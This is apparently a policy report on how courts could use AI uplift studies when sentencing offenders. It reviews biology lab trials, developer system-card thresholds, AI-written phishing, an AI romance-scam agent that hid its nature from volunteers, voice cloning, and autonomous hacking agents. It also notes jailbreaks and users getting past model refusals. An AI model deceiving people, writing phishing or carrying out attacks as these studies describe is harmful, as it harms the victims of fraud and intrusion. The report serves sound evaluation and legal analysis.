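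The evidence from the eight problem sets is limited. Ten people without science backgrounds did the six written and multiple-choice sets, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Only the 47 people who did the programming and long-form tasks were randomly assigned.

AI did not improve scores on one set, a long virology design problem, where the control group scored 58.2 percent and the AI group 53.4 percent. Both groups received the published paper that describes the method, and Zhang and colleagues think this meant participants had to read rather than search for information. That is plausible but unproven, because the organizers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If the explanation is right, a chatbot adds little for someone who already has the key document, and a defendant's downloads could matter as much as the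 chat log.

### Why the two results differ

Participants in both trials could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the choice of AI models does not explain the gap. A little of the gap comes from the different statistics, since 4.16 is an odds ratio and 1.42 is a risk ratio. But the computer-based trial's risk ratio, about 3.5, is still above 2.62, the top of the range for a typical laboratory task.

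A larger reason is that the trials measured success differently. In the computer-based trial, participants could score by submitting a chatbot's correct answer, and on most problem sets the best models working alone did better than the people using them. In the laboratory, participants had to use the advice they got to end up with living cells and intact DNA. Both groups at Active Site named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, perhaps because people learn manual techniques more easily by watching.

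Many of the laboratory novices also did not use the chatbots as well as they could have. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. But people who used the chatbots more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

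The chatbots' mistakes were another reason. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization whose staff also worked on the computer-based trial, later examined the Active Site chat transcripts with RAND. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave incorrect advice. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them, while a 2026 model got both right.

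Why the beginners failed affects how long the Active Site results stay useful. If they failed only because they lacked hands-on practice, a more accurate chatbot might not help them much. If they failed partly because of bad advice, newer models should help more, and the 2025 results are a poor guide to a crime committed with a 2026 model. Only another trial with people could show how much more beginners would achieve with newer models.

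*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues against relying on inexperience to prevent biological misuse, because the simplest route to it takes only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site results partly support this argument, since more than half of the control arm taught themselves to grow cells without AI. But almost no one completed the central tasks, so inexperience was still a considerable obstacle to the more complex work.

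### The Los Alamos study

The other laboratory study was much smaller. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work. Over three days, the participants tried to get ordinary laboratory bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone.

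On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. With groups this small, luck alone would give the ChatGPT group a first-attempt lead at least that large about one time in four. The researchers also helped people who got stuck, so even the results from the group without ChatGPT do not show what beginners can do by themselves.

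Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift researchers should stop aiming for statistical significance. They argue that people differ too much in ability and motivation, and that a yes-or-no answer leaves out most of what an observer can learn. They would rather record where people go wrong and how the AI changes what they do. In early sessions, for instance, a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

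Descriptions like this could help a judge read a chat log, because they show which kinds of advice beginners can use and which mislead them. But the argument depends on how people will use the results. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision, whereas a judge must decide whether an enhancement applies. The judge would also need the control arm, because four of five people succeeding with ChatGPT is less impressive given that three of five succeeded without it.

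Task difficulty limited both laboratory studies. The Los Alamos task was easy enough that most of the control arm eventually completed it, while the Active Site tasks were so hard that hardly anyone finished. Uplift is easiest to detect when people usually fail without AI but have a realistic chance of succeeding with it.

### Developers' trials and their thresholds

AI developers have mostly asked people to write plans, since they cannot let volunteers build a weapon. In 2024, OpenAI and RAND each reported no statistically significant uplift in planning a biological attack, but they had tested models from 2023, so those results are now only of historical interest. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic, with eight to ten people in each group.

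In April 2026, Anthropic described a more demanding trial in the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the group using the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 failures.

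The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. They did significantly better than the six who had only the internet, and also better than the ten who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and averaged 6.6. But the best procedure still had two critical failures, so none would have worked as written. Both sides in court could truthfully cite these results, the prosecution for the improvement and the defense for the lack of a working procedure. Whether the improvement added danger depends on whether the user could have found and fixed the remaining errors.

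Anthropic's threshold also does not measure uplift, because it depends only on the score of the people who had the model. A group of specialists who averaged 1.5 failures without AI would pass even if the model had taught them nothing. The difference from the control arm does measure uplift, but Anthropic did not set a threshold for how large it had to be.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos 5. Five teams, each with a biologist, an expert in operations and an experienced AI user, planned a biological catastrophe with the model's help. The teams reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps. In a separate trial on chemical weapons, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic found "significant uplift", but with such a small control group, one unusually weak chemist could have changed the result substantially.

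A related exercise gave every team the model and compared types of expertise. The teams designed a defense against a crop disease, and two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with plant specialists. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported a similar exercise in which the specialist teams did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. A defense lawyer could use either result to argue that training matters less when everyone has AI, which is relevant to the special-skill enhancement. But with only five or six teams, the rankings could easily change.

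For its release decisions, Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic harm. Like Monaco, it doesn't define "significantly" with a number. It relies partly on experts, who score the model's help from 0 to 4. A score of 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills some gaps. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic treated a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of this capability. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2.

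Amazon has set a much more explicit threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an unreleased model with 527 people who had little relevant training. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The participants wrote attack plans, and experts scored them without knowing who had used the model. Amazon called uplift "material" only if the improvement on some measure was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale. The improvement also had to appear both among people who used the model from the start and among people who used it to revise a plan they had already written.

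The biology part, with 139 participants, did not meet that threshold; only the radiological part did. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters and reported that the new version no longer exceeded the limits.

Amazon's rule is clear, but it can miss large relative effects. Its threshold is a tenth of the scale, or ten percentage points when the scale measures the chance that an attack succeeds. A model that raised that chance from 2 percent to 8 percent would quadruple it and still fall short. The experts' lowest average rating was a 7 percent chance that the AI-assisted biology plans would deliver a weapon, so the model could not have added ten points on that measure. It could still have met the threshold on others, such as the accuracy of a plan. The revision test has a different weakness. Everyone who revised a plan got both the model and a second day, and Amazon had no group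 that got only the extra day.

Some of the newest biology tests involve no human users. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), concerns AI systems working by themselves. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two OpenAI tests, in which the model predicts the results of experiments and invents computational methods. It also describes a test by Sequitur Research, in which the model carries out simulated laboratory work. These are capability evaluations, and they set no threshold for how much a person gains from using the AI.

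Trials with people are slow and expensive. Anthropic says it may omit them for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Mythos 5.1, urged the company to expand its evaluations with people. If developers skip these trials, a court may find that nobody has run one on the model a defendant used.

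### What a judge could quote

Suppose a man with no laboratory training tried to make a virus with a chatbot's help in August 2025, and the prosecutor asks for a longer sentence because he used AI. The judge could quote each biology trial accurately, but a small change in wording would misstate its findings.

| Evidence | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site, main outcome | Novices with AI did not finish more often, but too few finished to rule out a doubling | AI does not help novices make viruses |
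| Active Site, combined estimate | AI probably gave novices modest help with a typical laboratory task | AI made novices 42 percent more likely to produce a virus |
| Computer-based trial | AI raised novices' accuracy on hard biology problems from about 5 to over 17 percent | AI makes a novice four times as capable in a laboratory |
| Los Alamos study | Some beginners completed a three-day experiment with ChatGPT, and some did so without it | ChatGPT triples a beginner's chance of success |
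| Claude Mythos Preview trial | Trained biologists wrote better procedures with the model, but none that would work as written | The model enabled biologists to design a working procedure |
| Amazon trial, biology | The model's help did not reach the company's threshold | The model gave no help |

If "significantly" meant that AI must at least double the expected harm, a threshold based on the comparison with the fraud loss table, the combined Active Site estimate of 1.42 would be too low, though its range extends past 2. The computer-based result would easily meet the threshold, but it measures correct answers, not success in obtaining the virus this defendant needed.

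The prosecutor might prefer to quote Anthropic's own judgments, which are simpler than trial results. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic writes that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon. Later in the card, it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and that it has treated earlier models as passing as a precaution. Anthropic similarly says it added stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the Active Site trial, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. The judge could quote this reason as evidence that the company took the risk seriously in 2025, but not as a finding that the model had made anyone more dangerous.

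## What is known about fraud, phishing and hacking

Courts see far more cases of fraud and hacking than of biological weapons. Federal judges sentence nearly 5,000 people a year under the fraud guideline, which also covers most computer crime. Researchers can also test these crimes more realistically, because they can send a harmless phishing email to someone who doesn't know it is a test.

Researchers have measured some of AI's effects on these crimes more than others. In the table, severity is the harm per successful attempt, scale is the number of attempts, and concealment is how well the offender avoids detection.

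| Crime | Success | Severity | Scale | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | Clicks and passwords entered | Not measured | Cost and time per email | One test with an AI detector |
| Romance scams | Whether people installed an app | Not measured | Interviews with scam workers | Tests of content filters |
| Cloned voices | Whether listeners noticed | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
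| Hacking | Practice attacks completed | Field reports only | Speed and cost on practice systems | Field reports only |

None of the experiments measured how much money victims lost, although the amount lost usually affects a fraud sentence more than any other fact.

### Phishing emails

A phishing email imitates a trustworthy message so that the recipient will click a link or give up a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person or a small group. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 people with university ties to receive one of four kinds of email. Participants expected marketing emails and did not know the researchers would record their clicks.

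| Email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, adapted to get past filters | 12% |
| Written by a human expert | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with a person making corrections | 56% |

The click rate for the AI emails was 4.5 times the rate for the spam and no higher than the rate for the expert's email. The spam is the right baseline if the offender would otherwise have recycled an old scam, and the expert's email is the right one if the offender could have written a good email without AI. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 71 percent. The AI also had more information about the recipients, because it searched the web for each person's projects and colleagues, while the expert wrote a single email about research jobs for the whole group.

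The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), gives the same click rates. An expert witness who cited it as 2026 research would still be describing emails that a 2024 model wrote.

AI had done worse in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024). Among 112 participants, 30 to 44 percent clicked on emails from GPT-4, compared with 69 to 79 percent for emails that people wrote using an established method. AI seems to have caught up within about a year. However, the human-written emails had a lower click rate in the later study, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

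Two much larger experiments used university employees who had not volunteered. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, worked with a university's security team to send test emails to 9,129 people. Communications professionals wrote half the emails and an AI model wrote the other half. Recipients clicked on 10.9 percent of the human emails and 12.2 percent of the AI ones, and entered data on the fake website in 4.8 and 5.4 percent of cases, respectively. If the two kinds of email were equally likely to be clicked, an ordinary statistical test gives about a 7 percent chance of a gap in clicks at least this large.

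Nearly all of the difference came from one of the three scenarios, an email tied to current events, where 10.3 percent of people clicked on the AI version and 6.7 percent on the human one. Each scenario compared one human email with one AI email, so the AI may have produced one unusually good message. The scenario affected click rates more than the author did. About 21 percent of people clicked when the email seemed to come from their supervisor, whether a human or an AI wrote it, and under 5 percent clicked on a generic job offer.

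*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, presented at a security conference in 2026, tested automated tailoring on 7,700 people. Given only an email address, the system searched the web for information about the recipient and wrote a personal message for about three cents. Phishing Tackle, a security vendor, lists the click rates as 4.1 percent for generic emails written by people, 3.7 percent for generic emails written by AI, 10.0 percent for automated spear phishing, and 24.2 percent for spear phishing that people wrote for 100 recipients. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from one of the research institutes involved, puts the improvement over generic phishing at a factor of 2.4.

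AI helped by finding personal details about thousands of people, which would be impractical to do by hand. It made no difference when it only wrote the text, as the comparison between the two generic emails shows. That comparison is the relevant one for the fraudster in the first example, who had a chatbot write his messages. A prosecutor would need evidence that he had also used AI to research his victims before citing the factor of 2.4.

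Some studies that seem relevant cannot show uplift. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 clicked. This shows that such emails can fool older people, but the researchers sent no human-written emails for comparison. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants read emails with different amounts of workplace detail and chose what they would do. These hypothetical choices may be more cautious than what people do in a busy inbox.

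### What AI saves the phisher

Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write a tailored email by hand. Their AI tool did the same for about four cents. They used figures like these to calculate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable when the attacker targets a large audience.

That estimate rests on the questionable assumption that the human expert spends 30 minutes on every email, although the expert in the experiment wrote one email for 25 people. With Russian wages and a middling share of clicks that lead to payment, phishing by hand earns the expert $2 an hour less than an ordinary job, while phishing with AI earns about $95 an hour more. If the expert's half hour is divided among 25 recipients, the expert earns about $81 an hour more than from an ordinary job, close to the figure for AI. Heiding and colleagues reasonably answer that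 one text would not suit a larger and more varied audience. AI's cost advantage is therefore greatest for offenders whose targets have little in common.

Generic phishing is also very cheap. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of sending an email at about one cent. If tailoring it with AI adds three cents, then at the click rates from the 7,700-person study, each click costs about 24 cents with a generic email and 40 cents with a tailored one, excluding the time needed to write the generic text or build the AI tool. Tailoring gets more clicks from the same list of addresses, so AI could have more than doubled the number of victims for an offender with a limited list, such as one company's staff. An offender with millions of addresses could have reached the same number by sending more generic emails.

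The calculation also assumes that every victim loses $136, no matter how the phisher wrote the email, so it cannot show whether AI makes each fraud more harmful.

In a detection test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 363 phishing emails and flagged all 301 that AI had written. The ten it missed were all ordinary phishing emails from online databases. This is a reason to doubt the researchers' argument that AI will help conceal phishing by making every email different, which would defeat filters that look for known phishing texts. But Claude often cited the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, so a phisher with a less suspicious address might have escaped detection more often.

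### Romance scams

In a romance scam, the offender befriends someone online for weeks before suggesting a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested whether AI could do the befriending. Each of 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners for a week, believing that both were people. One was an AI agent that added typing errors and delays to its messages. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46 percent), and the human partners persuaded four (18 percent).

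The difference is large but uncertain. Luck alone would produce a gap of that size between 3 and 18 percent of the time, depending on how many volunteers agreed to both requests. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas real scammers may have months of practice. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle app, and some people may have preferred the productivity app. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending a stranger one's savings.

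Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them trafficking victims. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate and polish messages and draft replies. Some operations were testing whether one worker could use AI to chat with several victims at once. None of the operations had automated a whole scam, because trafficked workers still cost less than AI.

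These interviews are better evidence about scale than the experiment is, since they describe AI helping workers reach victims in more languages. They also reveal a problem with a use test. Without an exception for coercion, the test would apply to a trafficked worker ordered to paste messages into ChatGPT as well as to the manager who gave the order.

Content filters detected none of the romance-scam conversations. The messages looked like ordinary friendly conversation, and a human scammer's messages would probably have passed too, so the result doesn't show that AI made the conversations harder to detect.

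### Cloned voices

Barrington and colleagues (2025) cloned real people's voices with a commercial system. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that their listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80 percent of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, the listeners answered correctly about 60 percent of the time, not much better than guessing. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes a separate test in which 529 listeners classified 73 percent of recordings correctly.

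*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested whether listeners could tell AI voices from human ones in 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls. Listeners did worse than chance, often mistaking AI voices for human ones and also mistaking human voices for AI. This suggests that an AI caller can sound as human as a person, but it does not show that an AI caller is more persuasive than a human scammer, who already sounds human.

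A court would want to know how often people pay. Researchers could compare a call in a relative's cloned voice with one from a stranger who claims to be the relative on a bad line, and count how many people agree to send money in each case. Ghertler used his own voice when he got companies to send him money, so telephone impersonation can work without cloning. None of these listening tests made that comparison. Their listeners also knew that some voices might be fake, which most victims don't. But a victim who becomes suspicious can hang up and call the real person back.

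### Hacking with and without AI

Models are improving fast on hacking tests that they take without human help. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. In late 2026 two models solved its hardest range, which contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on December 1 with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

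A cyber range is easier to attack than a well-defended company in some respects. In an earlier report, AISI noted that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts. A high score on such a range shows that a model can complete an attack when nobody is trying to stop it, but is weak evidence that the model could avoid detection.

Some researchers try to convert model scores into estimates of real risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) starts from estimates of cyberattacks without AI, then asks experts how much a model with a given test score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. This method covers more of the factors that determine expected harm than any experiment does, but its estimates are expert judgments. The researchers also tried using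 AI models to supply the estimates, and a defense lawyer would raise this in court.

RAND ran the best trial with human participants, which AISI had commissioned. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, to work on hacking challenges with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. The AI group could use leading chatbots of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

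Participants attempted three chains of tasks, each imitating a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Hardly anyone in either group finished the two harder chains, and the estimates for completing a chain were generally not statistically significant. Novices' gains were largest on the first tasks, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than it helped them finish. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but those differences were not significant either.

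Models refused at least one request from half of the AI users, and 40 percent of those users needed three or more further attempts. In this respect, the trial is closer to a defendant's experience with a public chatbot than the Active Site trial is, because Active Site's participants used models without the usual safety classifiers.

Hacking contests provide larger samples but weaker comparisons. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and the best teams up to 4.1 times as many, while less skilled teams did worse. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers the same contest and reproduces a chart showing that AI's advantage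 narrows as expertise increases.

The two accounts may use different measures, such as the number of tasks a team finished and the share it solved. Either way, the teams chose whether to use AI, so the RAND trial, though much smaller, is better evidence about who gains from AI.

### Reports of real attacks

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used agentic frameworks, software that lets an AI model run hacking tools by itself. Developers had built the frameworks to test organizations' defenses. Attackers combined them with cheap downloadable models or bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

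Compared with human attackers without these frameworks, the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and their tools offered "no new capability" to a typical attacker. The NCSC still credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". The two statements are consistent if the uplift consists of attempting known attacks faster, more often and at lower cost.

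Defenders could also easily detect the agents, although the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. For now, an AI-assisted attack may be less dangerous in this respect than the same attack by a careful human. The Justice Department assumed the opposite in its letter, which listed delayed or avoided detection among the dangers of AI.

There is little evidence about severity. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for further activity. To judge whether AI made the damage worse, a court would also need to know how much damage similar attacks cause without AI.

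Field reports can also lag behind events. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that on November 3 officials had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced the rise and dated it to September.

Anthropic tried to score how much AI had helped people who used it for cyber operations. The share it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of its study period to 56 percent in the second. The rise could mean that AI was giving offenders more help, that more capable offenders had started using it, or that investigators had become better at spotting serious cases.

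### When an agent does the work

The people in the RAND trial used a chatbot's answers to carry out the attack themselves, whereas an agent can carry it out without them. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they intervened only when a process froze. People with 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours.

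By the usual definition, a beginner who gets these results from an agent has received very large uplift, even though the beginner has not become any better at hacking. If the agent does nearly everything, everyone who can start it will get about the same result, and an uplift trial will add little to a cheaper test of the model alone.

For such tasks, a model's own score may be a good estimate of what a beginner can achieve with it. Chatbots' scores were a poor estimate because people often failed to use their advice. But RAND's researchers operated the agent themselves, so their claim that a novice could do the same depends on the novice being able to install the software, choose a target and recognize when something has gone wrong. A trial could test whether novices can do these things.

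Before agents existed, offenders who lacked skill could also use malicious code that a skilled programmer had written, or pay someone else to carry out the attack. For a defendant who used an agent, the fair comparison may be with hiring that person, which would differ mainly in price and availability. Suppose a hacker charges $2,000 for an attack that an agent can carry out for $20, with the same chance of success. An offender with $2,000 could then pay for 100 attacks instead of one, but a trial in which each participant attempts only one attack would find no difference in success.

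Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, similarly argues that a shortage of experts has limited what states can achieve with cyberattacks, and that AI agents will ease that shortage. To measure this, researchers would have to give participants a budget and a fixed amount of time, then count the practice networks they break into.

Agents also make evidence of a person's own ability less reliable. Carnegie Mellon CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut?* describes a 2026 hacking contest in which some participants used AI agents to attempt the challenges. The logs recorded automated scanning and wrong answers submitted faster than a person could type them. If a prosecutor cites a defendant's contest results to prove special skill, the defense can now reply that an agent may have earned them.

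An agent may benefit from someone else's crime. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by building on the progress a different model had already made in the same system. If that happened in a real attack, the defendant's low cost and quick success would partly reflect the earlier break-in. The defendant might not know about it, and testing the agent on an untouched system would not show how much the break-in had helped.

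## Where uplift trials can mislead a court

An honest, carefully run uplift trial can still mislead a judge about how much AI helped an offender. The researchers who run these trials know most of the reasons, and Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 of them in the summer of 2025 about the problems they had met. The resulting paper is *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), where RCT stands for randomized controlled trial. Some of these problems exaggerate AI's help, which would push a judge toward a longer sentence, while others hide real help.

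### Too few people and too few successes

The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the researchers ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. That may be enough when people often succeed, but not when hardly anyone does, which is common with dangerous tasks. By the standard formula, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubled success rate, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

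| Success without AI | Success with AI | Needed for the one-in-20 standard | Needed for the one-in-200 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 | 130 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 330 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 730 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 3,900 |

Researchers have to guess the success rate when they plan a trial, and those who ran the Active Site biology trial guessed far too high. So did subject experts and skilled forecasters, who predicted that 12 percent of the internet-only group would finish the central tasks, about twice the actual share, and 27 percent of the AI group, about five times the actual share.

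The usual mistake is to read "no significant difference" as "no difference", which favors the defendant, but small trials can also mislead in the prosecution's favor. If AI has a modest real effect, a small trial will reach statistical significance only when luck makes the effect look larger than it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that when social and behavioral scientists repeated published studies with new participants, the effects were typically less than half as large. If a trial of 30 people finds a large effect, a judge should expect a bigger trial to find a smaller one.

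Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to estimate the expected success rate more accurately, and longer trials to give people time to finish. Researchers can also report their results in a form that others can combine, because pooling several small trials of similar tasks may make it possible to measure an effect when each trial is too small to do so.

### What the control group may use

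Two of the biology trials kept AI answers out of the control group's web searches. Active Site's firewalls blocked the AI summaries that search engines now display, and Zhang and colleagues had participants use Google's "Web" tab, which omits these summaries. Most people who search the web today get the summaries without asking, so the trials compared chatbots with a kind of search that is becoming rare.

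If the judge must decide whether AI made the crime more dangerous, a trial should compare the chatbot with search without AI, because a search engine's AI summary is also AI. But that trial may exaggerate the chatbot's contribution if the question is what the defendant gained by choosing it over an ordinary search, which can include such summaries.

Updating the baseline as technology improves can cause the opposite error. Suppose each new model raises the success rate by a fifth, and researchers always compare the new model with the last one. Each trial would yield a risk ratio of 1.2, which sounds minor, but after five models the success rate would be about 2.5 times the starting rate. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. A defense lawyer could cite any of the five trials to argue that AI had made little difference.

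The interviewees wanted the field to agree on standard control conditions for common settings, and wanted each study to state which tool or method the AI replaced. A judge could then check whether the trial made the comparison the law requires.

### When the control group uses AI anyway

Patients in the control group of a drug trial usually cannot get the drug, but people in the control group of an uplift trial may have a chatbot on their phones. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet-only group admitted in an exit survey that they had occasionally used AI. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues recorded every request made through their own platform but could not rule out AI use elsewhere. They thought cheating was unlikely because most people doing the written tasks were hourly staff who got no bonus for correct answers. Bonuses might make volunteers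 try as hard as a real offender, but they would also give the control group a reason to cheat.

Such contamination can substantially shrink the measured effect. Suppose 10 percent of people succeed without AI and 30 percent succeed with it, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI and gets the full benefit. The control group's success rate rises to 14 percent, and the risk ratio falls from 3 to about 2.1.

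Removing the cheaters can introduce a new error, because they may be the most determined people in the control group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends comparing everyone by the group they were assigned to, and separately estimating the effect of actually using AI. The simplest way to estimate that effect is to divide the difference in success by the difference in AI use. In the example, success differs by 16 percentage points and AI use by 80, so the estimate is 16 divided by 0.8, or 20 points, which is the true effect. This method assumes that the assignment affected success only by changing whether people used AI.

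The same correction can matter when people in the AI group barely use the AI, as happened with a few participants at Active Site. A trial that measures the effect of access includes these people in its results. A defendant in an AI case did use AI, so the effect of access may understate the effect of use.

Researchers try to prevent contamination by lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI websites and keeping the groups apart. Some let participants admit at the end, without penalty, to breaking the rules.

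Participants in an uplift trial inevitably know whether they have a chatbot. People who expect it to help may try harder, and people without one may give up sooner. Both would exaggerate the effect of the AI's answers. Expectations can also be wrong. Over the eight weeks of Active Site's trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had. A defendant's own opinion of how much a chatbot helped is therefore weak evidence.

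### How volunteers differ from offenders

Researchers cannot recruit people who are planning an attack, so they use students, employees and other volunteers. Romero-Severson and colleagues think a representative sample is "probably impossible". In Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues gave each participant about a page on an imaginary attacker's life, beliefs and motives. The attacker had a budget of $7,500 for three of the four types of weapon. These details may make the plans more realistic, but reading about an attacker's grievance does not give volunteers that grievance or the willingness to spend a year acting on it.

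The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. An offender with a year to spend might succeed without AI, so a trial lasting a few hours or weeks could exaggerate how much AI matters. But an offender might also persist through a chatbot's bad advice until something works, when a volunteer would have stopped, so the trial could understate AI's effect.

Aguirre and colleagues attribute novices' early gains in the RAND hacking trial to some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. Someone who had already decided to break into a company would not need the motivation, so some of the measured benefit might not apply to them.

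Researchers can at least show whom they studied. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that they measure people's expertise and experience with AI before assigning them to groups, balance the groups on both, and compare the sample with the population they want to learn about. Amazon's biology participants, for instance, had passed at least one college course in a relevant subject but had no degree in one. A court could learn little from their results about a defendant with a doctorate in microbiology. People in the same trial also differ from one another, which is a separate problem when a court applies an average to one person.

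### Harmless tasks in place of crimes

An ethical trial has to leave out the harm itself, and most trials also leave out other parts of the crime, such as buying materials or avoiding the police. Suppose AI raises the chance of completing the laboratory stage of an attack from 20 to 40 percent, and the remaining stages together succeed 5 percent of the time with or without AI. The chance that the whole attack succeeds then rises from 1 to 2 percent. The risk ratio is 2 in both cases, but AI adds 20 percentage points to the chance of completing the laboratory stage and only 1 to the chance of completing the attack. A prosecutor who cited the 20 points as the added danger would overstate it twentyfold.

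A trial understates the danger if AI also helps with a stage the researchers left out. One interviewee warned Paskov and colleagues that a study has to pick one route to an attack, and finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on the others.

An uplift trial's result can reverse depending on when people start using AI. Gupta and colleagues found that, for at least one type of weapon, planning with the model from the start and using it to revise a finished plan had statistically significant effects in opposite directions. A defendant who brought a finished plan to a chatbot could therefore get a longer sentence based on a result for people who used the model from the start.

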